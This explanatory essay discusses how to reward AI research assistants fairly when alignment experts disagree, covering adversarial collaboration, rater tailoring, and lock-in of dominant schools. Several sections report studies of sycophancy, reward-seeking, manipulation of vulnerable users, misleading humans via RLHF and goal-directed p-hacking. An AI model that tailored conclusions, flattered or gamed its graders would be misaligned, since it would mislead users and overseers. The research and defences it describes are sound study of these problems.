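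Asking raters which school they belong to would remove the need to infer their positions. Predicting each school's ratings, much as Li and colleagues suggest for different types of users, would mean people don't have to judge every output. But with only one formal rater, that person's taste would still count as the whole school's endorsement.

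## Having rival schools agree on tests in advance

Bridging rewards whatever rival schools both like, including bland surveys. A developer could instead ask the rivals to agree on a test before anyone knows the result. Scientists call this adversarial collaboration. People who disagree design a study together, register conflicting predictions and agree beforehand what each result would mean.

The University of Oxford credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with advocating the method more than 20 years ago. In 2001, Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published an early example. The disagreement was over whether a common error, judging "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, disappears when a problem is stated in frequencies.

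### A test of two theories of consciousness

In the largest recent example, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. In integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and is located mainly at the back of the brain.

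Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded brain activity in 120 participants with brain scanners, in 102 with magnetic sensors, and in 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Two or three laboratories used each method. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

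| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Predicted: the front carries it. Found: the front distinguished faces from objects, but mostly not which way a face was turned | Predicted: the back carries most of it and the front adds nothing. Found: as predicted |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Predicted: a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. Found: only the first | Predicted: activity at the back throughout. Found: as predicted for the kind of image, but not for its orientation |
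| Which regions act in step? | Predicted: a brief link between the front and visual areas. Found: no link on the registered measure, but one on a measure added later | Predicted: a lasting link within the back. Found: no lasting link on either measure |

The worst result for workspace theory was that the second burst it predicted did not appear. Of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed both bursts. Integrated information theory did worst on its prediction of a lasting link, which was also missing.

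Both sides had endorsed the experiment, but both found reasons to discount their failed predictions. Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch said the results supported their theory overall. They blamed the missing link partly on the electrodes, only 12 of which were in the early visual areas, and objected that the analysis had relaxed a registered rule for selecting them. Dehaene emphasised the first burst, which occurred even when an image was irrelevant to the participant's task. He suggested people may never have consciously noticed the images disappear, because the task didn't depend on it.

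Dehaene also objected that participants saw every image clearly, so the study couldn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. A later defence of workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the study therefore left the theory's most central predictions untested. Ferrante and colleagues had accepted a similar limit from the start. They could test where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, but not the theory's mathematical or computational core, so supporters could change the location and keep the core.

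The New York Times (2025) reported that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the paper and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Another critic, Joel Snyder, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

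The study did settle some narrower questions. For example, the front of the brain responds briefly to images that don't matter to the task, but researchers could not tell from that response which particular face or object a person was seeing. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and the wider dispute continues. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes a new paper by two senior researchers who argue that neither theory has proved its worth.

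Adversarial collaboration made the predictions precise, but it couldn't make the losing side accept the results. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. That may be enough for an AI developer, who can decide what to reward even if neither school concedes.

### A collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting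 and debating, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. This is not very surprising, since the groups would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to bring them much closer together.

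Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

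The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. Worried participants gave theoretical arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. Empirical and conceptual alignment researchers differ in a similar way, so a shared experiment may shift one school's views much more than the other's.

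Most of the questions won't be settled until 2030, so it is too early to say which group made better short-term predictions. Even then, ambiguous wording may make some questions hard to settle. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell whether the crux about copying required an AI to restart deactivated copies of itself or to do something much harder, breaking into secure computer systems.

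### Agreeing on what to do

Rivals can sometimes agree on what to do without settling their main dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI 2027*, published the same month, predicted a rapid path to superintelligence. In September, a guide in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter of the same name as their essay discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

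Two months later, both sets of authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade. But they agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits. They also want governments to be able to track AI progress, and oppose letting AI improve itself without monitoring.

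Unlike the other two projects, the statement involved no experiment, and its authors chose which points to include. Still, it suggests that rival schools may find it easier to agree that a test is worth running than to agree on what it will find.

### Turning an agreed test into a reward

A developer could reward an AI for designing tests that rival schools accept:

1. Two schools name a claim that they dispute.
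2. The AI proposes an experiment and states what would count as a pass.
3. The schools estimate how likely a pass is if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.
4. Each school scores the test's fairness from 0 to 10, and lists any reasons it might later have for dismissing the result.
5. The AI receives its reward for the design.
6. Other AI agents run the experiment, and a neutral rater checks that they followed the plan.

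AI has already assisted one adversarial collaboration between psychologists (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Using rival schools' agreements on tests as a training reward would go a step further.

In the ten-rater example, suppose the experiment in output D tests the method in output A, which lowers a model's score on a deception benchmark. Empirical researchers are 70% confident that the method makes the model more honest in general. Conceptual researchers are only 20% confident, because they think the model has mostly learned to recognise the benchmark. The experiment places the model in 200 new situations where nobody seems to be checking its answers, and the method passes if at least half of the improvement remains.

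Both schools agree that the method has a 90% chance of passing if it makes the model more honest and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts with confidence c should then have, after a pass, confidence

0.9c / (0.9c + 0.4(1 − c))

After a fail, 0.1 replaces 0.9 and 0.6 replaces 0.4.

| | Before | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical researcher | 70% | 84% | 28% |
| Conceptual researcher | 20% | 36% | 4% |
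| Undecided developer | 50% | 69% | 14% |

A pass would leave the schools almost as far apart as before, while a fail would halve the gap. Either result would be useful to the undecided developer, which is a numerical example of Seth's point.

The reward should therefore depend on how much the test could reveal as well as on whether both schools think it is fair. A simple version is

reward = lower of the two fairness scores × (chance of a pass if the claim is true − chance if it is false)

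If the schools disagree about the chances, the developer can use whichever school's estimates give the smaller difference.

| Proposed test | Fairness (empirical, conceptual) | Chance of a pass (claim true, claim false) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original benchmark | 9, 8 | 95%, 95% | 0 |
| New situations written by empirical researchers alone | 8, 3 | 90%, 70% | 0.6 |
| D: new situations that both schools have approved | 7, 7 | 90%, 40% | 3.5 |

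Both schools consider repeating the benchmark the fairest test, but it earns no reward because it can't distinguish between their views. A literature survey would earn none either, since it tests no prediction. This reward is therefore much harder to win with bland work than a bridging score is. Arguments like B and theorems like C also earn nothing unless someone derives a test from them, so this reward would suit only part of the AI's training.

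The schools have to rate how fair a test is before they see the result, because afterwards the loser has a reason to find fault. Cogitate shows why they should also list the objections they might raise if they lose. Its designers knew that the disappearance of an image would be irrelevant to the participants' task, so Dehaene could have raised that objection in advance, and the team could have made the disappearance relevant to the task. They couldn't know exactly where the patients' electrodes would be, but they could have agreed on a minimum number in each region.

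The reward shouldn't depend on whether the method passes, or the AI would learn to design tests that produce the favoured result. The formal researcher has no stake in this dispute and could be the neutral rater. But the experience with Lau suggests asking other schools for objections early, since people outside a collaboration may reject a test that both participants accept.

Once the result is known, the developer can add each school's prediction to its track record. In this example, the empirical school gave a pass a 75% probability and the conceptual school gave it 50%, so one result would be weak evidence about which school predicts better. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way to combine many such results. The Intrepid consortium is testing integrated information theory alongside other theories of consciousness. It plans to use a Bayesian comparison of registered predictions,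 as set out in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

### Where agreed tests fall short

Many of the most important disputes concern AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose the schools disagree about whether the method in A will work on a far more capable model that can deceive its supervisors. Conceptual researchers may expect the method to pass every test on today's models whether or not it would work on the more capable one. If they put the chance of a pass at 90% in both cases, the reward is zero and no result changes anyone's mind. The schools could look for an earlier sign, such as whether the method works less well on each larger model in a series, but they would have to agree that this trend is evidence about the far more capable one.

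A school may also refuse to risk its central claims, either by offering only minor predictions or by giving a low fairness score to any test it expects to lose. Cogitate gave more weight to predictions that were central to a theory, and a developer could do the same. A neutral rater could also review low fairness scores and ask the school to name a specific flaw that the AI could fix. But some refusals would be honest. An essay in Nautilus points out that theories of consciousness often try to explain different things, and the same is true of alignment schools. A researcher who wants a definition of agency may have no stake in how a deception experiment turns out.

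The procedure also takes a lot of time. Cogitate took seven years from the first plans to publication, including two years of design and trial runs. The AI risk project took eight weeks, but its 22 participants probably spent about 1,200 hours on it in total. AI agents like those Chen and colleagues studied can speed up the experiments, but not the negotiations between people.

Giving the reward before the experiment runs avoids some of the delay, but training would still need thousands of fairness scores. Ye and Benton's lighter method had used 4,500 gradings by its first update. If one rater from each school spent six minutes on each of 4,500 proposed tests, they would spend 900 hours between them, not counting discussion.

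A developer could have the schools negotiate a few dozen tests in full, then train a reward model for each school to predict that school's fairness scores and estimates for the rest. The AI might then learn to propose tests that the reward models score as fair but the schools wouldn't consider fair. To catch this, the developer would need to keep asking both schools to judge a sample of new tests, and to run enough of them to see whether the losing school still accepts the result.

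## When AI researchers write for the rater's school

An AI that can guess who will rate its work can get higher ratings by writing for that person. Tailoring is a change in an AI's output caused by information about its rater. Agreeing with a rater isn't proof of tailoring, because the rater may be right. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore includes a prompt for judging whether an answer's stance, framing, emphasis or hedging would plausibly have been different without information about the rater.

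A policy can tailor its work in three ways, from mildest to most serious:

- wording: it explains a statistical test to a conceptual researcher but not to an empirical one
- topic: it proposes a benchmark method to an empirical researcher and a theorem to a formal one
- conclusion: it uses the same data to tell one school that a method works and another that it doesn't

Tailoring wording to raters is often good communication, since they can't judge work they don't understand. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, accordingly scores how well an answer fits the user's situation separately from sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement.

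Whether tailored topics are harmful depends on the developer's plan. A developer who gives the formal school a share of the agent runs wants those agents to write theorems. But if raters only see the kind of research they like, the developer never learns what they think of anything else.

If AI researchers tailor their conclusions so that each school reads that the latest experiment supports its own view, the schools can't use the experiment to settle their disagreements, and more research may push them further apart.

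### How tailoring arises without intent

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely in similar situations. If specialists rate the tasks in their own field, a task's topic is a clue to who will judge it. Raters who write the tasks or comment on drafts also leave traces of their style in the policy's input. Models can use such clues. In the TASTE experiments, models that had seen example ratings often relied on particular raters' preferences among techniques.

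Suppose an empirical or a conceptual researcher from the ten-rater example will judge an output, with equal probability. Output D, the experiment on a disputed prediction, earns 7 from either. A policy could instead write the benchmark method, A, when it expects the empirical researcher and the argument, B, when it expects the conceptual one. It earns 9 if it guesses correctly and 2 if it doesn't, so with a probability q of guessing correctly it earns on average

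9q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 7q

This is more than 7 once q exceeds 71%. Tailoring the conclusion can raise the average rating even with a much weaker clue to the rater's school. If each school gives a report 8 for the conclusion it favours and 6 for the opposite one, a policy that always reaches the same conclusion averages 7, and one that tailors its conclusion averages more if it guesses the school better than chance. With per-school reward models, the policy doesn't need to guess if its instructions name the school.

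*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed that a policy can learn to treat people differently in this way. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. An average over all users would therefore barely reveal the problem.

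### Early evidence on pleasing and persuading people

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants were more positive about a text when the user claimed to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The researchers also analysed 15,000 human comparisons of AI answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

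In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families for one form of sycophancy, dropping an answer because a user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely did this, but every version with further training did. That training can include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause.

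The best-known evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing has serious flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although correctness barely improved. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training.

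In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story. When they fixed both problems and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

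The correction makes the original result a poor guide to ordinary training, but it also suggests that persuasive errors are likely when, as in the original result, the policy can't work out the right answer and the reward model can't check it. Raters often can't check claims about future AI systems either.

### Do AI researchers change their conclusions?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI researchers change their conclusions to suit rival schools of alignment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It measured four models' views on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, then asked each model which side it would prefer to defend before a judge. The models switched sides much more often when a description of the judge suggested that the judge held the opposite view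 than when they had no description.

The models were asked to persuade, which encourages switching, while a request for a research report might not. But Carro and colleagues also found that another AI model rated arguments against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it, so high ratings for quality don't rule out tailoring.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they believe that the grader and the developer want different things. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. A copy from late in the run broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it had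 learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it believed its grader rewards.

Other experiments give the AI analyst a belief instead of describing its reader. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, then had them all analyse the same data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups still reached opposite conclusions after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove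 any real relationship.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same question and found that a stated anti-immigration belief left the average estimates of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, nearly unchanged. But when told to select results that fit the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex rose only from three runs to five. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, likewise found across almost 5,000 runs that calling a hypothesis plausible had a modest effect, while asking for confirmation had a large one.

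These results don't fully agree, perhaps because Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs and had every agent pick one result out of 100. The effect of asking for confirmation may be more relevant to training, because raters from a school who consistently score one conclusion higher are in effect asking for it.

### A changed-rater test

A developer could test for tailored conclusions directly:

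1. Give the policy the finished results of an experiment and ask for a report.
2. Tell it that an empirical, conceptual or formal researcher will rate the report, or leave the rater out.
3. Repeat this many times for each version of the request.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced a report write down its conclusion in a standard form.
5. Compare the conclusions between versions, and between repeats of the same version.

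*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) shows why conclusions and tone need separate scores. Balani and Panda varied the instructions for interpreting four sets of results and collected 480 AI-written reports. When the AI was told to be brutally critical, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect. When a confounding factor explained the results, the same instructions changed the tone of 25 of 30 reports but made none of the conclusions wrong.

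Their AI judge also marked those 29 reports both as wrong in substance and as different only in tone, which contradicts the definitions it was using. The standard form in step 4 should avoid this problem.

Suppose the policy writes 100 reports for each version of the request, all about output D, which tests whether a method makes a model more honest in general. These figures are invented:

| Stated rater | Uses mainly benchmark terms | Proposes another benchmark next | Concludes that the method works in general |
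|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 45 | 52 |
| Conceptual | 15 | 20 | 30 |

The 40-point drop in the last column means that at least 40 of every 100 reports must depend on the stated rater for their conclusion. With 100 reports per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points. An empirical and a conceptual report picked at random would reach different conclusions 58% of the time, but that figure overstates the rater's effect because two reports for the same rater would differ 42% of the time.

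Reports written for different schools can honestly reach different conclusions. In the worked example of an agreed test, the two schools start with different expectations, so a pass leaves them with different confidence in the method. But the strength of the evidence is the same for both, since a pass is 2.25 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Step 4 should therefore record the strength of evidence claimed in a report, as well as the conclusion given to the reader.

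The correct answer may also be that experts disagree. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has a separate label for claims with substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides. A report should describe such a claim as contested, no matter who will read it.

A capable policy might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a trap. A developer could borrow their method and fine-tune copies of the policy to expect different raters. It would take less work to leave the kinds of clues that occur in real tasks, such as a comment in one school's typical style.

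### Defences

The simplest defence is to hide who will rate the work. A developer can remove names, word tasks neutrally and assign raters at random instead of by topic. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, so wording matters. With two equally likely schools and no clues, the policy can guess the rater's school correctly only half the time, so in the earlier example D again earns more than tailoring the topic.

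Hiding the school from the policy completely would prevent a developer from giving each school a share of the research. The developer could instead tell the policy the school when it chooses a question, then have raters from randomly chosen schools judge the report. The policy could still aim its conclusions at the largest school in the pool, but not at individual raters.

Fixing the conclusion before assigning a rater is a stronger defence. The policy records how it will interpret each possible result, runs the analysis and submits a short conclusion. The developer then chooses a rater, after which the policy may change the explanation but not the conclusion.

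The runs that Alizadeh and colleagues studied suggest that someone other than the policy should set the rule for interpreting results. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 Claude Code plans that stated such a rule ended in support for the hypothesis. With instructions to find support, at least six of the eight plans with a rule did. A policy that has the desired answer in advance can write a rule that is easy to satisfy, or interpret a strict one loosely. It might also run the analysis before registering a plan, a problem that *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises for research on models that anyone can already query. The developer should therefore withhold the data until the rule is final.

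Rewriting reports in neutral language before scoring, as TIGER does with research ideas, removes persuasive wording. This would have helped with the harsh tone in Balani and Panda's experiment, but not with the 29 reports that wrongly doubted a real effect. Rewriting can also delete caveats that raters need, so the developer should check that the new version keeps the same uncertainty.

Raters from a second school could check the claims, since they have less reason to leave a conclusion unquestioned when it favors the first school. But they may find nothing wrong with the final report. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of a human panel approved 78% of a sample. An analysis can be reasonable by itself even if the agent picked it from 100 because it gave the desired answer.

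The second school therefore needs a record of every analysis the agent tried. Miao and colleagues also propose an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. A developer could estimate it by having other agents repeat the work without any information about the rater. Each analysis cost $1.68 in their study, so 20 repeats would cost about $34. Twenty repeats are too few to measure very small m-values, but enough to show when hardly any other agent reaches the same conclusion.

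The second school's objections also have to affect the reward. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, and often gave accepting scores to papers whose integrity they had questioned. When the second school raises a specific factual objection, a developer could withhold the reward until a neutral rater decides that the policy has answered it.

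## How a dominant school could entrench itself

A second school can check an AI's conclusions only while that school still has people to do it. Lock-in, in which one school's current majority among raters secures its future majority, could gradually remove those people.

A school owes its majority to lock-in if it would have lost on the same evidence had it started smaller, even if its views happen to be right. A majority can also grow because the evidence supports its views. Physicists accepted relativity because it passed tests that older theories failed, and they would probably have accepted it whichever theory most of them had started with.

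### How a majority could feed on itself

Training AI on expert ratings could create a loop:

1. The majority's ratings raise the reward for its own kind of research.
2. The policy writes more of that research.
3. New researchers learn the field from what the policy writes, and developers recruit raters from among them.
4. The new raters score the next policy, which has also learned from the earlier policy's papers.

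A simple model describes the school's odds, meaning its share of raters divided by everyone else's share:

next odds = E × (present odds)ᵏ

The exponent k measures how strongly a majority feeds on itself, and E measures how far new evidence favours the school. In the ten-rater example, the empirical school has 60% of the raters, or odds of 1.5. If the evidence favours nobody (E = 1), its share changes like this:

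| Exponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

These exponents are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the actual exponent for alignment research. It could be below 1 if developers sought out raters with unusual views.

A single round isn't enough to determine the exponent. A rise from 60% to 69% fits an exponent of 2 with neutral evidence, but it fits equally well with an exponent of 1 and evidence that favours the school by a factor of 1.5, which would be justified convergence. If nothing else changed, the next round would distinguish the two cases, because the figure would reach 84% in the first and 77% in the second.

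Experiments could measure the parts of the loop separately. A developer could train policies on ratings from pools with different mixes of schools, then count what kinds of research each policy proposes when the task leaves the choice open. To measure the effect on people, the developer could give new researchers randomly chosen reading lists and compare their later ratings. If the odds of the policy writing a school's kind of research are the rater odds to the power 4, and the next rater odds are those output odds to the power ½, the exponents multiply to give k = 4 × ½ = 2. The raters' effect on the policy could well be steep, since replacing one rater in the ten-rater example changed which output ranked first. But the loop as a whole may still be weak if new researchers are hard to influence.

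### How the worse theory can win

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, present a model in which a false theory wins even though its supporters are no more biased than anyone else. Scientists belong to one of two paradigms, Better and Worse, without knowing which is which. They never switch, and they train students in their own paradigm. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, a permanent post.

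Unbiased evaluators would reject a share α of Better candidates and a larger share, 1 − β, of Worse ones, because a better theory tends to produce better research. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the field's power. They then add a bias that makes Worse evaluators more likely than unbiased ones, by a proportion ε, to reject Better candidates and to accept Worse ones. Better evaluators are less likely than unbiased ones to do either, by the same proportion.

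The Worse paradigm can take over only if power is low, meaning that

1 − β < α + ε / (1 + ε)

and if the Better paradigm's starting share is below

½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)]

Suppose unbiased evaluators would reject 50% of Better candidates and 55% of Worse ones, and the bias is 0.1. Power is then below the 59% needed for the Better paradigm to win from any starting share, so it must start with more than a critical share of the posts, here 24%. If it starts with 10%, its candidates get tenure 46% of the time and their rivals 49%, so it dies out. If it starts with 30%, it eventually wins. The weaker the tests, the closer the critical share gets to one half, however small the bias.

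The same reasoning applies wherever the people who pass a test become the next judges. Akerlof and Michaillat mention grants and publication, and a rater pool that recruits successful researchers would be another example. Alignment research has weak tests for its most important questions, and the PLOS ONE reviews suggest that scientists tend to favour their own school. The model's least realistic assumption is that nobody changes sides. A school of alignment can also be right about one question and wrong about another, so there may be no single Better paradigm.

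### British research assessment

The closest historical case is in British economics. From 1992, the bodies that fund British universities distributed over 90% of their research money according to ratings by panels of academics. *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (Lee, Pham and Gu, 2012) argues that this helped drive out heterodox economics, a group of schools that reject the mainstream's central assumptions.

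Their account closely resembles the loop above. The panels' members came largely through the Royal Economic Society. Of the 30 members Lee and colleagues counted, 28 were mainstream. Departments believed that the panels favoured 27 core journals, so they hired people who could publish there. Higher ratings then brought more money for hiring. By 2008, the correlation between a department's rating and its share of articles in those journals was 0.88.

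| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions from the 27 journals | 18% (1992) | 39% (2008) |
| Submissions of heterodox work | 3.2% (1992) | 1.0% (2008) |
| Heterodox economists in departments with a research rating | 83 (late 1990s) | 33 (2012) |
| Heterodox economists in economics departments without one | 47 | 45 |
| Heterodox economists outside economics departments | 24 | 57 |

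The total number of heterodox economists fell only from 154 to 135. Most of the change was in where they worked, which matters for lock-in because the rated departments had about five-sixths of the research students. Some of the fall from 83 to 33 happened because the number of rated departments fell from 38 to 28.

Universities also left the process voluntarily. *An investigation into the role played by research assessment* links low scores to withdrawal from the next economics assessment. None of the universities created since 1992 submitted to the economics panel in 2014.

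Stockhammer (2021) reports in *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* that half of the 2,388 economics outputs submitted to the REF in 2014 came from just 19 journals. The REF's rules rejected the use of journal rankings, yet a measure of journal rank explained 80% of the variation in universities' average scores. Stockhammer notes that prestige may have influenced panel members, but also that the top journals may have published the best work. The correlation can't show which explanation is right.

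Other economists blame the heterodox schools themselves for their decline. *Is There a Future for Heterodox Economics?* (Hodgson, 2019) argues that a left-wing ideology defines these schools more than any shared idea of what should replace the mainstream. According to *Heterodox economics as seen by Geoffrey Hodgson* (Lavoie, 2020), Hodgson also attributes part of the decline to weak quality control. *We need to offer something better to the scholars of the future* (Heise) replies that access to professorships matters more than better research or a unified theory.

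Lee was a heterodox economist, and the paper compares the process to cultural genocide, so its interpretation needs more caution than its counts. It also has no comparison country, and heterodox economists have had limited success even in the United States, which has no such national assessment. Remapping Debate's *Mainstream economists on the defensive* describes a similar dispute there over whether political purges or lack of merit explains this. Minority schools also won few professorships in France. The British system therefore probably sped up a decline that had other causes. Whether it was lock-in depends on what would have happened with more heterodox economists on the early panels, which nobody can test.

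### Rewards learned from citations

A developer might hope to avoid choosing raters by learning from the whole scientific community. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained reward models on 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair came from the same field and period, but one paper had many more citations. The largest of their newer models picked the more cited paper in 83% of pairs from 2025, after the training data ended. It also picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of pairs of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, so citations and reviews seem to reflect much the same taste.

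Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the model as the reward model to train a policy that proposes follow-up research. Nobody carried out the policy's ideas, but three other AI models judged them likely to have more impact than the untrained policy's in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73% with a reward model that had not learned from citations, so citations account for only part of the improvement.

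A reward based on citations could favour whichever school is growing. Suppose every paper cites ten papers that its own school published the year before. If a school publishes 100 papers every year, each gets ten citations. If another school doubles its output from 100 to 200, each of its earlier papers gets 20. A policy trained on these citations would write more of the growing school's kind of research, and if people published and cited that work, the school would grow further. Comparing papers within a field doesn't remove this advantage when both schools belong to the same field. Tong and colleagues trained only one generation of models, so their experiment doesn't show whether this feedback loop would occur.

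### Counting the same opinion twice

Lock-in could also arise because people trust an AI that has learned from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who estimate a quantity from their own noisy observations and an AI's advice. The AI bases its advice on their earlier estimates, but they treat that advice as independent. Each person's opinion therefore comes back as apparent confirmation and counts twice, then four times, and so on.

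Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With ten people and equal trust in both directions, trust above 0.32 is enough. With 100 people, the threshold is 0.1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group. A rater pool could meet this condition if raters consulted an AI judge that had learned from their past scores.

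The evidence for this is still thin. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that could see all their opinions. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics, but the simulated people never received new evidence that might have corrected them.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Over time, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied for GPT-4 but more varied for GPT-3.5. Variety tended to fall faster after a model update, though only two of the six checks on individual users were statistically significant. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor measure of what they believe.

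### Does AI narrow science?

In a much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 to see how AI affects which topics scientists choose. They used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers are close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less than other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

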